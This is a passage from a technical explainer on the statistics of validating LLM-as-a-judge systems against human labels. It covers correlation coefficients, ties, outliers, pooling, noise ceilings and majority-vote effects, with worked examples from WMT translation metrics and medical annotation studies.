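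### The assumption of equal error rates

The arguments for J and phi both assume that the judge has the same true and false positive rates for every model it evaluates. Collot and colleagues state this assumption and note that it can fail, for instance when a judge favours responses from its own model family. A single score for the judge won't reveal this problem, as with other errors that differ between groups.

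In the earlier example, Judge A's flag rates differed by 2.5 points between models with true violation rates of 8% and 12%. If its false positive rate were three points higher for the safer model than for the other, it would flag 22.2% of the safer model's responses and 21.9% of the other's, making the safer model look slightly worse. On a test set with equal numbers of responses from both models, Judge A's J would fall only from 0.61 to 0.60.

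A high J offers some protection, because it takes a larger difference in false positive rates between models to reverse their order. In this example, the difference must be about 2.7 points for Judge A and 2.1 points for Judge B. But Judge A raises false alarms almost twice as often, so its false positive rate may also vary more between models.

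## Correlation between automated and human scores

Apart from phi, researchers use correlation mainly for ratings and continuous scores, where a judge's scores rarely match the human ones exactly. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists Pearson's r, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau as common coefficients in studies of LLM judges. All three range from −1 to 1, and unrelated scores give a value near 0.

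### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line on a plot of the judge's scores against the human ones. It is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores. It measures how closely the judge's ranking of the items matches the human ranking, regardless of the gaps between scores.

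Kendall's tau also concerns order, but it compares two items at a time. A pair is concordant if the judge and the human prefer the same item, and discordant if they prefer different ones. Without ties, tau is

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

A tau of 0.8 therefore means that the judge puts 90% of pairs in the human order and 10% in the opposite order.

Suppose one of the company's employees rates the severity of five violations from 0 to 10, and three judges rate the same violations.

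| Annotator | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge E | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Judge F | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Judge G | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

| Measure | Judge E | Judge F | Judge G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Spearman's rho | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Exact agreement | 0% | 80% | 60% |
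| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Lin's concordance coefficient | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Judge E adds one point to every human score, so all its correlations are perfect even though it never gives the right score. Judge F gets four scores right and scores the fifth far too high, which lowers Pearson's r but not the two rank coefficients. Pearson's r and exact agreement rank the three judges in opposite orders.

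*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) recommends reporting both Pearson and Kendall when the scores' spacing and order matter. Neither coefficient would reveal Judge E's extra point.

### When a shift in the scores matters

Lawrence Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, from 1989, lowers the score for a shift:

concordance = 2 × covariance / [variance of x + variance of y + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

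For Judge E, the covariance and both variances are 2 and the means differ by 1, so the coefficient is 4/5 = 0.80. The intraclass correlation has several versions, and only some are lowered by such a shift. Judge E gets a perfect 1 on the "consistency" version but 0.83 on the "absolute agreement" version. If a study reports an intraclass correlation without naming the version, readers cannot tell whether a shift would have lowered it.

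Both coefficients also depend on how much the items differ. If the human scores were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and a judge scored each item one point higher, Lin's coefficient would be 0.998. The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the two scores, would still be one point. This measure has the advantage of being in the units of the scale, but it needs a baseline, as accuracy does. An annotator that gave all five violations a 3 without reading them would have an error of 1.2 points, hardly worse than Judges E and F.

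Whether the shift matters depends on how the scores are used. If the company only wants to know which of two chatbots commits the more serious violations, Judge E's extra point does no harm, because it raises both averages equally. If staff review every violation with a severity of 4 or more, they review two of the five based on the human scores and three based on Judge E's. A shift also matters when the company publishes an average severity or compares scores from different judges.

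Correlation is also unaffected by a change of scale. A judge that halved every human score would have an r of 1, even though two chatbots that people scored 4 and 6 on average would get 2 and 3 from it.

The subsample correction described earlier easily removes a constant shift, but if the shift varies between chatbots, each chatbot needs its own human-scored subsample.

Language models differ in how they use a scale. Choi and colleagues note that one model may use all five points while another effectively uses three. They also note that a judge can separate good from bad responses about as finely as people do, yet be consistently more lenient. They therefore compare the whole distribution of a judge's quality estimates with the human distribution. This comparison can reveal leniency, but it can't replace correlation, because its result would be the same if the judge's estimates were shuffled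 among the items.

A task at WMT 2026, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, shows why the cut-off needs separate attention. Entrants had to identify translations without errors, and the organisers ranked entries by phi. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes an entry in which a language model scores each translation and a cut-off turns the score into a yes or no. During development, Garland and Berger compared two systems that separated good from bad translations about equally well across all cut-offs. One had a slightly higher best phi, but its phi fell much faster as the cut-off moved away from the best value. The human annotation method was new that year, so nobody could know the best cut-off in advance. Garland and Berger therefore looked for a prompt whose phi stayed fairly stable over a range of cut-offs, even if its peak was lower.

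### A narrow range of quality lowers r

Suppose a person gives eight responses the scores 1 to 8 and a judge gives them 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8 and 7. The judge is off by one point every time.

| Responses included | Pearson's r | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.90 | 1 |
| The best four | 0.60 | 1 |
| The best two | −1 | 1 |

The judge is no worse on the good responses. They just differ less from one another, so an error of one point is more likely to change their order. If the judge's errors are unrelated to quality, the expected correlation is

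r = s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the human scores and e is that of the judge's errors. With e at 1 point, r is 0.89 when s is 2 points, 0.71 when it is 1 point and 0.45 when it is half a point.

A developer who tests a judge on responses from a mix of weak and strong models will get a higher r than one who tests it on a single strong model, because the human scores vary more. The r from the single strong model is the relevant one for someone choosing between two good versions of a chatbot. Correlations from different datasets can't be compared without knowing how much the human scores varied in each, so studies should report the standard deviation of the human scores next to r.

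Noise in the human scores lowers r too, which limits how high even a perfect judge can score.

### One outlying system raises it

Four chatbots have average human scores of 9, 9, 8 and 8, and an automated judge gives them 9, 8, 9 and 8. Pearson's r between the two sets of scores is 0. If a fifth chatbot gets a 0 from both the people and the judge, r rises to 0.98. Spearman's rho rises only to 0.56, because ranks don't reflect how far the fifth chatbot is behind the others.

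This happened on a large scale in machine translation. WMT has for years tested metrics, the programs that score translations. In 2014 its organisers switched from Spearman to Pearson for comparing average scores of whole translation systems, because many systems were almost equally good and Spearman heavily penalised metrics that ranked them in the wrong order. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) recalculated the 2019 results without outlying systems.

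| Scoring program | Languages | r, all systems | r, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-2 | English to German | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| BLEU | English to German | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| ESIM | English to German | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 | English to Russian | −0.77 | 0.13 |
| BLEU | Gujarati to English | 0.83 | 0.97 |

Two of the 22 English–German systems accounted for all of YiSi-2's correlation. Including them also made BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one, look nearly as good as ESIM, a trained neural network. An outlier can also lower r if the program wrongly gives a bad system a high score, as the last two rows show.

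Mathur and colleagues identified outliers from the human scores alone, using distance from the median. Removing the systems on which the program and people differed most would have deleted the program's mistakes. The researchers also warn against reporting only the correlation without outliers, since a program that rates a terrible system highly has a serious fault. Publishing the correlations with and without outliers, or the scatter plot, avoids this problem.

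### Pooling can create or hide a correlation

Researchers often pool responses from several models and prompts and calculate a single correlation. This correlation can differ greatly from the one within each model or prompt.

| Group | Human scores | Judge's scores | r within the group | r when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak chatbot | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | −1 | |
| Strong chatbot | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 | −1 | 0.86 |
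| English responses | 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | |
| Italian responses | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 0.31 |

In the first two rows, the judge scores the better chatbot higher but ranks each chatbot's responses in exactly the reverse order. The pooled correlation of 0.86 would look like good evidence that it can grade single responses. In the last two rows, the judge ranks the responses perfectly within each language but scores much more leniently in Italian, so pooling hides how well it ranks them.

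Deutsch and colleagues describe three ways to calculate a correlation for single translations, and each suits a different use:

- Pool everything. This suits someone who will compare scores across different source texts and different systems.
- Calculate the correlation among the systems' translations of each source text, then average over the texts. This suits someone who wants to choose the best of several answers to the same prompt.
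- Calculate it among each system's own translations, then average over the systems. This suits someone who wants to find the worst answers of a chatbot already in use.

Prompts that vary in difficulty can inflate both the pooled correlation and the correlation for each system. A judge could get a fairly high correlation by recognising hard prompts and giving every answer to them a low score, yet be of no use for choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

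### Averages over systems and scores for single items

A judge's scores can correlate modestly with human scores on single responses and almost perfectly on system averages. Suppose human scores for single responses have a standard deviation of 1 point and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. By the formula above, the correlation for single responses is 0.45. Suppose also that the chatbots' average human scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Averaging over n responses reduces the standard deviation of the judge's error to 2/√n.

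| Responses per chatbot | Error in the judge's average | Correlation between averages |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

The judge scores single responses no better in the last row than in the first. The high correlation supports using the judge to rank chatbots on 400 responses each, but not to decide which response a user sees.

Averaging removes only errors that are independent of the chatbot. If the judge also scores some chatbots too high, perhaps because they write longer answers, collecting more responses doesn't reduce that bias. If these biases have a standard deviation of 0.3 points across chatbots and are unrelated to the chatbots' quality, the expected correlation can't rise above about 0.71.

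A correlation between averages also rests on very few data points, since each system counts as one. The standard 95% interval for r, from Fisher's transformation, is

tanh[artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)]

For an r of 0.90 over six systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 0.99. With only three systems, a judge that scores at random ranks all of them correctly one time in six. Mathur and colleagues found that, among German–English systems, BLEU's correlation with human scores was −1 for the top four and 1 for those ranked second to fifth, although the two sets share three systems.

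Checks on single items can also be small. In *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a study of a maternal health chatbot in India, clinicians reviewed 59 responses to calibrate an LLM judge. If a check of that size found an r of 0.69, the median in the review of healthcare studies described earlier, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.53 to 0.80. With 500 items, it would run from 0.64 to 0.73. Both intervals assume independent items, and ten responses to the same prompt provide less information than one response to each of ten prompts.

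### Ties in human ratings

People who rate on a five-point scale give many items the same score. If 60% of responses get a 5, 30% a 4 and 10% a 3, then 46% of all pairs are tied. Scores based on counting errors produce ties too. WMT (2026) starts each translation at 100 and subtracts 10 points for each marked major error and 2.5 for each minor one, so a translation with one major error gets the same score, 90, as a translation with four minor ones.

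Tied pairs are neither concordant nor discordant, and the versions of Kendall's tau differ in what they do with them. The original version, tau-a, keeps ties in the denominator. With 46% of pairs tied, even an exact copy of the human ratings would have a tau-a of only 0.54. The most common version, tau-b, adjusts for this:

tau-b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_j)]

C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, T_h is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores, and T_j is the number tied only in the judge's. A judge that exactly copies the human scores now gets 1. But a judge that scores on a fine scale and never ties can reach at most the square root of the share of pairs not tied in the human scores. In the example, that is √0.54 = 0.73, even if the judge never contradicts a human preference.

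Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six translations:

| Annotator | Scores | Pairs wrong, out of 15 | Tau-b | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | | | |
| First program | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Second program | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The first program reverses one pair and reproduces all six ties. The second gets every preference right but misses all six ties. Tau-b gives them nearly the same score, and several older versions of tau that WMT used give the second program a perfect score.

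Tau-b has another weakness when researchers average it over source texts. If a program gives all translations of a text the same score, tau-b is undefined for that text, and in practice the text drops out of the average. In data from WMT's 2022 contest, the program MaTESe had an average tau-b of 0.281 over 773 texts, while Metric-X had 0.270 over 1,133 texts but 0.296 on the same 773 as MaTESe. Deutsch and colleagues could also raise Metric-X's average tau-b substantially by rounding its scores, which produced ties on the hard texts and removed them from the average.

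They propose pairwise accuracy instead, which is the share of all pairs that the program either orders as people did or ties as people did:

pairwise accuracy = (C + pairs tied in both) / all pairs

This would penalize programs that produce decimals, because they almost never give two translations exactly the same score. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold. For each program, the method tries every threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. Suppose people score three translations 5, 5 and 3, and a program scores them 0.91, 0.89 and 0.70. Without calibration, the program gets two of the three pairs right. With a threshold of 0.05, the first two translations are tied and it gets all three right.

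The choice of measure changed the ranking of the 2022 programs. The table shows results for English to German, with ranks out of 18 in brackets. GEMBA-GPT-4 is an LLM judge, and the last row is a dummy program that ties every pair. The middle column shows an older version of tau. When a program ties a pair, this version leaves the pair out if people tied it too and counts an error otherwise.

| Program | Tau-b | Older WMT version | Pairwise accuracy, calibrated |
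|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.605 (1) |
| MaTESe | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 0.582 (4) |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 0.573 (6) |
| Ties every pair | 0.000 (17) | −1.000 (18) | 0.534 (18) |

The LLM judge ranks first, fifteenth or sixth depending on the measure, mostly because it ties 70% of pairs. Pairwise accuracy is the most sensible of the three measures, but it has the same drawback as ordinary accuracy. People tied 53% of these pairs, so the dummy program scores 0.534 without evaluating anything, and the best program scores only seven points higher. Readers need to know the share of human ties to interpret pairwise accuracy.

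Whether to reward ties depends on what a tie means. In the 2022 data, professional translators marked errors, and most ties were between translations in which they had found none. It is reasonable to expect a program to recognise those as equally good. But two responses that both get a 4 out of 5 may still differ in quality if the scale is too coarse to show the difference, so a judge that prefers one isn't necessarily wrong.

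The calibration also uses the human scores that the program is then tested against. Deutsch and colleagues consider this fair because every program gets the same treatment. But for Chinese-to-English translation, a threshold from one year's data didn't work well on the next year's, where the share of ties had risen from 23% to 41%. The threshold therefore shouldn't be used as a general rule for when a difference in scores is real.

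### What WMT uses now, and how LLM judges do on it

WMT has since dropped both Pearson's r and Kendall's tau from its main rankings. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) explain that rank-based measures assume the least about how a program spaces its scores, while Pearson's r assumes a linear relationship and is sensitive to outliers. For single translations, they used pairwise accuracy with tie calibration, comparing only translations of the same source text.

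Soft pairwise accuracy measures how well a program's scores for whole systems agree with human scores. Ordinary pairwise accuracy counts a pair of systems as right if the program and the people prefer the same one, even if the difference between the systems is too small to mean anything. The soft version also considers how certain each preference is. For each pair, it calculates one p-value for the difference in the human scores and another for the difference in the program's scores, then gives a credit of one minus the difference between the two p-values. If the p-values are 0.02 and 0.40, the credit is 0.62 instead of the 1 that ordinary pairwise accuracy would give. In 2025 the two versions gave nearly the same scores, but the soft one separated the programs into 20 statistically distinct groups instead of 10.

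WMT (2026) announced that it would rank entries in its 2026 score-prediction task by their correlation with human scores at both levels, but did not name the coefficients. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a similar contest for spoken language, uses Kendall's tau-b for single segments.

The 2025 contest is also one of the broadest recent checks of LLM judges against human scores. It included 12 general-purpose models, all given the same prompt. The results below are averages over 14 language pairs, each with about 20 translation systems.

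| Program | Whole systems | Single translations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 (compares meaning with a human translation) | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF (counts character sequences shared with a human translation) | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| Baseline that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Baseline that sees only the source text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 was in the top group for whole systems, but for single translations it did slightly worse than a baseline that never saw the text being translated. The two columns use different measures, so its 0.849 for systems and 0.489 for single translations can't be compared directly. A baseline that sees only the source text must give every translation of that text the same score, so its 0.193 on single translations implies that people tied about 19% of pairs. A program that never tied and ordered the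 translations at random would get half of the remaining 81% right, for a score of about 0.40, which is not far below GPT-4.1's.

Claude 4 is below it, which probably doesn't mean that its preferences were worse than random. LLM judges tend to give only a few round scores, and tie calibration can add ties but can't break them. Because human ties are so rare, a judge that often gives two translations the same score is marked wrong on many pairs. Asking such a judge for finer scores, or averaging several runs, might raise its result considerably.

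Lavie and colleagues don't know why simple programs like chrF beat the language models at scoring single translations, which hadn't happened in recent years. They suggest that the unusually long and difficult texts, the smaller number of texts and the wider range of languages may have contributed. Each translation also received only one human annotation, and the noise in these scores averages out only when they are combined for a whole system.

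GPT-4.1's figure of 0.849 supports using the model to choose between translation systems of the kind tested, given enough text from each, but not to pick the better of two translations of the same passage. A study that reported only the first column would not show this limitation.

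## Human labels as the yardstick: majority votes, noise and choice of panel

All the measures so far treat the reference label as correct. When it is wrong, an automated annotator loses credit for a correct label or gains credit for repeating the mistake.

### How errors in the reference limit the score

Suppose the company's staff label 90% of responses correctly, a judge labels 95% correctly, and neither is more likely to be wrong where the other is. With only two labels, they match when both are right or both are wrong:

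0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

A perfect judge would score 90%. Researchers call this highest expected score the noise ceiling. Errors in the reference also shrink the differences between judges, so the two here differ by five points in true accuracy but only four in measured accuracy.

A majority vote makes human labels more accurate if people make different mistakes. If three employees are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 97% of the time. But if all three misread the same clause of the policy, a majority vote won't correct the error.

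Errors in the reference labels distort scores most when a label is rare. The next table shows the scores a perfect judge would get if staff mislabeled 2% of violations and 2% of acceptable responses.

| True share of violations | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | Cohen's kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 8.3% | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 2.7% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

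In the last row, 1,000 responses contain 27 violations. Staff wrongly label about 19 of the 973 acceptable responses as violations, and the perfect judge appears to miss these 19. Youden's J doesn't depend on prevalence when the reference is correct, but here it falls from 0.96 to 0.58. A team that measures a recall of 0.58 on rare violations should recheck the supposed misses before concluding that the judge is inaccurate.

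### When people and programs make the same mistakes

The calculation above assumed independent errors. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) show in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* how much the result depends on this assumption. Suppose staff label 90 of 100 responses correctly and a judge agrees with them on 90.

| Judge | Errors where staff are right | Staff errors it repeats | Agreement with staff | True accuracy |
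|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 100% |
| Repeats half the staff's errors | 5 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Repeats all the staff's errors | 10 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 80% |

A program with an observed score of 90% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to 100%. Knowing the staff's exact error rate doesn't narrow this range, because the true accuracy also depends on how often the program and the staff are both wrong on the same response. Resnick and colleagues consider it unsafe to assume that a program's errors are unrelated to people's. That assumption is especially doubtful for a language model, which was trained on human writing and may make mistakes on the same responses that confuse people.

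A score above the ceiling can be a warning that the judge repeats human mistakes. If staff are right 90% of the time and a judge agrees with them 95% of the time, the judge must have repeated at least half of their mistakes, so its true accuracy is at most 95%.

Many teams recheck only the items on which the program and the people disagree. For the judge in the last row, rechecking those items would confirm that staff were right all ten times and leave its score at 90%, although its true accuracy is 80%. To find shared mistakes, the team also has to recheck a random sample of the items on which both agree.

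### The ceiling on correlation

Noise limits correlation too. Suppose each person's rating is the item's true score plus a random error. The reliability of one person's ratings, R₁, is the share of their variance that comes from true differences between items:

R₁ = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

It equals the expected correlation between two people's ratings. Averaging over k people divides the error variance by k. Putting this into the formula gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

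R_k = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

If the averages of two comparable panels correlate at R_k, a perfect judge's expected correlation with one panel's average is √R_k. This is higher than R_k because the judge's scores contain no noise.

In the SummEval dataset, for example, three experts rated 1,600 summaries of news articles. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, puts the reliability of one expert's coherence ratings at 0.559. For three experts, the reliability is 3 × 0.559 / (1 + 2 × 0.559) = 0.792, so the ceiling is √0.792 = 0.89.

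| Experts per summary | Reliability of the average | Correlation ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that every item has the same number of ratings and that people are equally noisy on all items. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, drops both assumptions. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the variance of the items' average ratings.
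2. For each item, divide the variance of its individual ratings by their number. This estimates the noise in that item's average.
3. Average these noise estimates over the items and subtract the result from the variance in step 1.
4. Divide by the variance in step 1 and take the square root.

Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives an equivalent ceiling from the number of votes per item.

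Nobody can observe a perfect judge, so Cumlin tested the method indirectly. The square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between two similar panels. Cumlin split the raters of four datasets in half and compared the squared ceiling calculated from one half with the actual correlation between the halves. The figures were 0.80 and 0.80 for one set of speech clips, 0.73 and 0.73 for films, 0.50 and 0.50 for music, and 0.26 and 0.30 for another set of speech clips. A standard intraclass correlation gave 0.90 for the films, far above the actual 0.73, probably because the number of ratings per film ranged from 5 to 583.

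Dividing a measured correlation by the ceiling, known as correction for attenuation, estimates what the correlation would be without noise in the human ratings. For 2,500 clips with five ratings each, Cumlin reports correlations and ceilings for DNSMOS Pro, a program that predicts how people rate the sound quality of speech. The last column below shows the corrected correlations.

| Clips | Correlation | Ceiling | Corrected correlation |
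|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Bandpass filtered | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Clean | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| With bursts of distortion | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Noise in the ratings explains part of the program's poor result on distorted clips, but the correlation is only 0.56 even after correcting for that noise, so most of the shortfall comes from the program's own errors. The ceiling is lower for clean clips, probably because they differ less in quality.

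The corrected figure estimates the correlation with the average rating of an unlimited number of similar people. If those people all rate long answers too highly, this shared bias remains part of what the correction takes as the true score.

### Majority vote or one rater at a time

If five employees label each response, the company can compare the judge with their majority vote, or compare it with each employee separately and average the five scores. Most studies use the majority vote, on the reasonable assumption that it is less noisy than individual labels. Resnick and colleagues argue that scoring against each person separately is usually better.

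Their argument is simplest when there is no correct label and people just have different views. A judge's label is then useful to the extent that people agree with it, so we should estimate the chance that it matches a randomly chosen person's label. Scoring against one random person per item estimates this chance without bias, and averaging over several people makes the estimate more precise. A majority vote overstates how widely the most common view is held. Suppose 60% of people consider each post in a set offensive, and a program labels them all offensive. The program agrees with a random person 60% of the time, but it matches the majority of three people 65% of the time, the majority of eleven 75% of the time, and the majority of a very large panel always.

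Scoring against the majority label can also reverse the ranking of two judges compared with scoring against individual staff. Suppose that 40 of 100 responses are clear, with 95% of staff choosing the same label, and 60 are borderline, with staff split 55% to 45%. Judge P matches the majority on all 40 clear responses and 30 of the borderline ones, while Judge Q matches it on 30 clear responses and 50 borderline ones. Q therefore agrees with the majority more often (80% against 70%), but P agrees more often with the individual staff members on average (68% against about 61%).

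| Annotator | Match with the majority of all staff | Match with a random employee |
|---|---|---|
| Judge P | 70% | 68% |
| Judge Q | 80% | 61% |
| Typical employee | 71% | 66.5% |

Judge Q scores higher against the majority label because every response counts equally, even those on which staff are almost evenly divided. But Judge Q gets ten clear cases wrong, and staff would agree with Judge P more often. Scoring against each staff member's label separately gives lower figures, since no judge could exceed 71% here, so readers need to see the human figure alongside the judge's.

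If the policy defines a correct answer for every response and the majority always finds it, Judge Q really is more accurate. The choice of method therefore depends on two conditions, which Resnick and colleagues call objectivity (each item has a correct label) and equanimity (an error does the same harm whether the item is obvious or borderline).

| Does each item have a correct label? | Are errors on obvious and borderline items equally harmful? | What to score against |
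|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Each person separately, then average |
| Yes | No, errors on obvious items are worse | Each person separately, as a practical choice |
| Yes | Yes | The correct labels, such as biopsy results for tumours |
| Yes, but nobody can obtain it | Yes | No method is justified |

In the last case, Resnick and colleagues prove that no panel size is guaranteed to give a program the score it would get against the correct labels. Larger panels aren't always better, since one person's labels can rank two programs correctly when a majority vote of three people reverses the order.

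They consider this case uncommon, because questions without an obtainable answer are usually subjective and errors on obvious items usually do more harm. This may be too optimistic, since a company can believe that its policy has one right reading, care equally about every violation and still have only staff opinions to check against. Such a company can at least report both scores. If the scores rank the judges differently, as in the example, the result depends on how the company treats borderline cases, and it should decide that before choosing a judge.

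### When a person's own vote counts towards the majority

Studies often score individual people against the majority to see how well a human does the task. If that majority includes the person's own vote, the score is too high. Three people who label by tossing coins would each match their majority 75% of the time, while a program that tossed a coin would match it only 50%. This 25-point advantage shrinks with larger panels but is still 16 points with seven people.

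A medical study shows the size of this effect. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026) had five to seven specialists read 604 recordings of patients' brain activity to find status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure that needs urgent treatment. The researchers compared each specialist and a commercial detection program with the specialists' majority vote, then repeated the comparison leaving out the vote of the specialist being compared. The table converts their percentages into counts of the cases found.

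| Specialist | Majority includes own vote | Majority excludes own vote | Program, same majority without that specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 4 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 6 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 7 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The specialists' median recall falls from 75% to 60%. Each specialist misses the same number of cases in both columns (two for Specialist 1, for example), and only the number of cases found changes. When a specialist's "yes" creates the majority, the recording becomes a positive case that this specialist has automatically found. A "no" can't create a positive case, so it can't add a miss.

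Comparing the program with the inflated human figures would have made it look worse than it was. It found 7 of the 8 cases identified by the full panel, and its median recall in the fairer comparison was 100%. It also raised more false alarms than the specialists, with a median specificity of 93.5% against their 98.7%. The majority judged that 36 of the 43 recordings it flagged were not status epilepticus, though most of those 36 showed other abnormalities.

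The choice of specialists mattered at least as much. A common standard in this field is agreement between two of three experts. Five specialists read every recording, and the number of positive cases by that standard ranged from 4 to 18, depending on which three formed the panel.

The study can't settle whether the program is better than a specialist. The seven comparisons reuse mostly the same eight cases, and at least 80% of the specialists agreed on only two of those cases. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the program. The researchers had no follow-up data, so nobody knew which patients really had status epilepticus. If a missed case harms the patient equally whether or not it was easy to see, the study falls into the situation for which Resnick and colleagues found no justified method.

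Leaving each person out in turn is also the basis of the alternative annotator test, which the next section explains.

### Items on which people are unsure

An average over all items can hide how well a program does on the clear ones. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) divided items by how much people had agreed on them. In one of their datasets, MNLI, five people had labelled each pair of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers ran Claude 3 Sonnet 20 times on each pair and took its most common answer.

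| Items | Share of items | Alpha among the five people | Alpha, model and human majority | Model matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Krippendorff's alpha for all items shows about as much agreement between the model and people as among people. On items where people agree, the model agrees with them less than they agree with each other, while on items where people disagree, it agrees with them much more. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that uncertain items create an illusion that the model reproduces the human majority.

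A simulation with random labels illustrates the effect. If two people disagree on a yes/no item, their agreement is zero. A third label chosen by coin toss must match one of them, so it agrees with them more than they agree with each other. With enough such items, even a random annotator looks as good as a human.

However, comparing the two alpha columns exaggerates the contrast. The researchers selected the items in the second row because all five people agreed on them, so alpha among those people had to be 1.00. A sixth person would probably have fallen short of that too. The last two rows have the opposite problem, because they contain only items on which the people disagreed.

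The first row isn't a fair comparison either. It compares agreement between individual people with agreement between two majority votes, which are less noisy. Individual people match the majority 88% of the time, and the model matches it 82% of the time. But the majority includes each person's own vote. Excluding that vote would lower the 88% to about 84%, so the model was probably slightly worse than a typical annotator overall.

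The most useful result is that the model gave the same answer as the human annotators on 89% of the items where all five agreed. Most of its answers on the other 11% are probably real mistakes. On SNLI, a similar dataset, the model disagreed with unanimous annotators on one item in five. An overall alpha of 0.72 doesn't show either figure, and any study with several labels per item can report such figures without collecting more labels.

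Elangovan and colleagues also recommend looking at how the model uses the scale. On SummEval's coherence ratings, Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.49 with the experts' median, compared with 0.55 among the experts. But it never gave the lowest rating and hardly ever gave the highest, while the experts' median was the highest rating for over 24% of summaries.

For subjective ratings, they propose grouping items by the median human rating and comparing the distributions of human and model ratings within each group. Their measure, binned Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the distributions are identical. It avoids treating one rating as correct, but they acknowledge that it can miss disagreements on single items. They therefore suggest also reporting agreement on the items where people were unanimous.

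### Items with more than one defensible label

One person can also consider several labels reasonable for the same item. A comment may be toxic if meant seriously but harmless if meant as a joke, and the guidelines may not specify which reading to assume. Annotators usually have to pick one label anyway. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this a forced choice. The alternative is a response set, in which each person marks every label that could reasonably apply.

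Forcing annotators to choose one label loses information. In the table below, 100 people label two comments, and those who find both labels reasonable split evenly when they must pick one.

| Comment | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Forced choice "toxic" | "Toxic" in the response set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
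| Second | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

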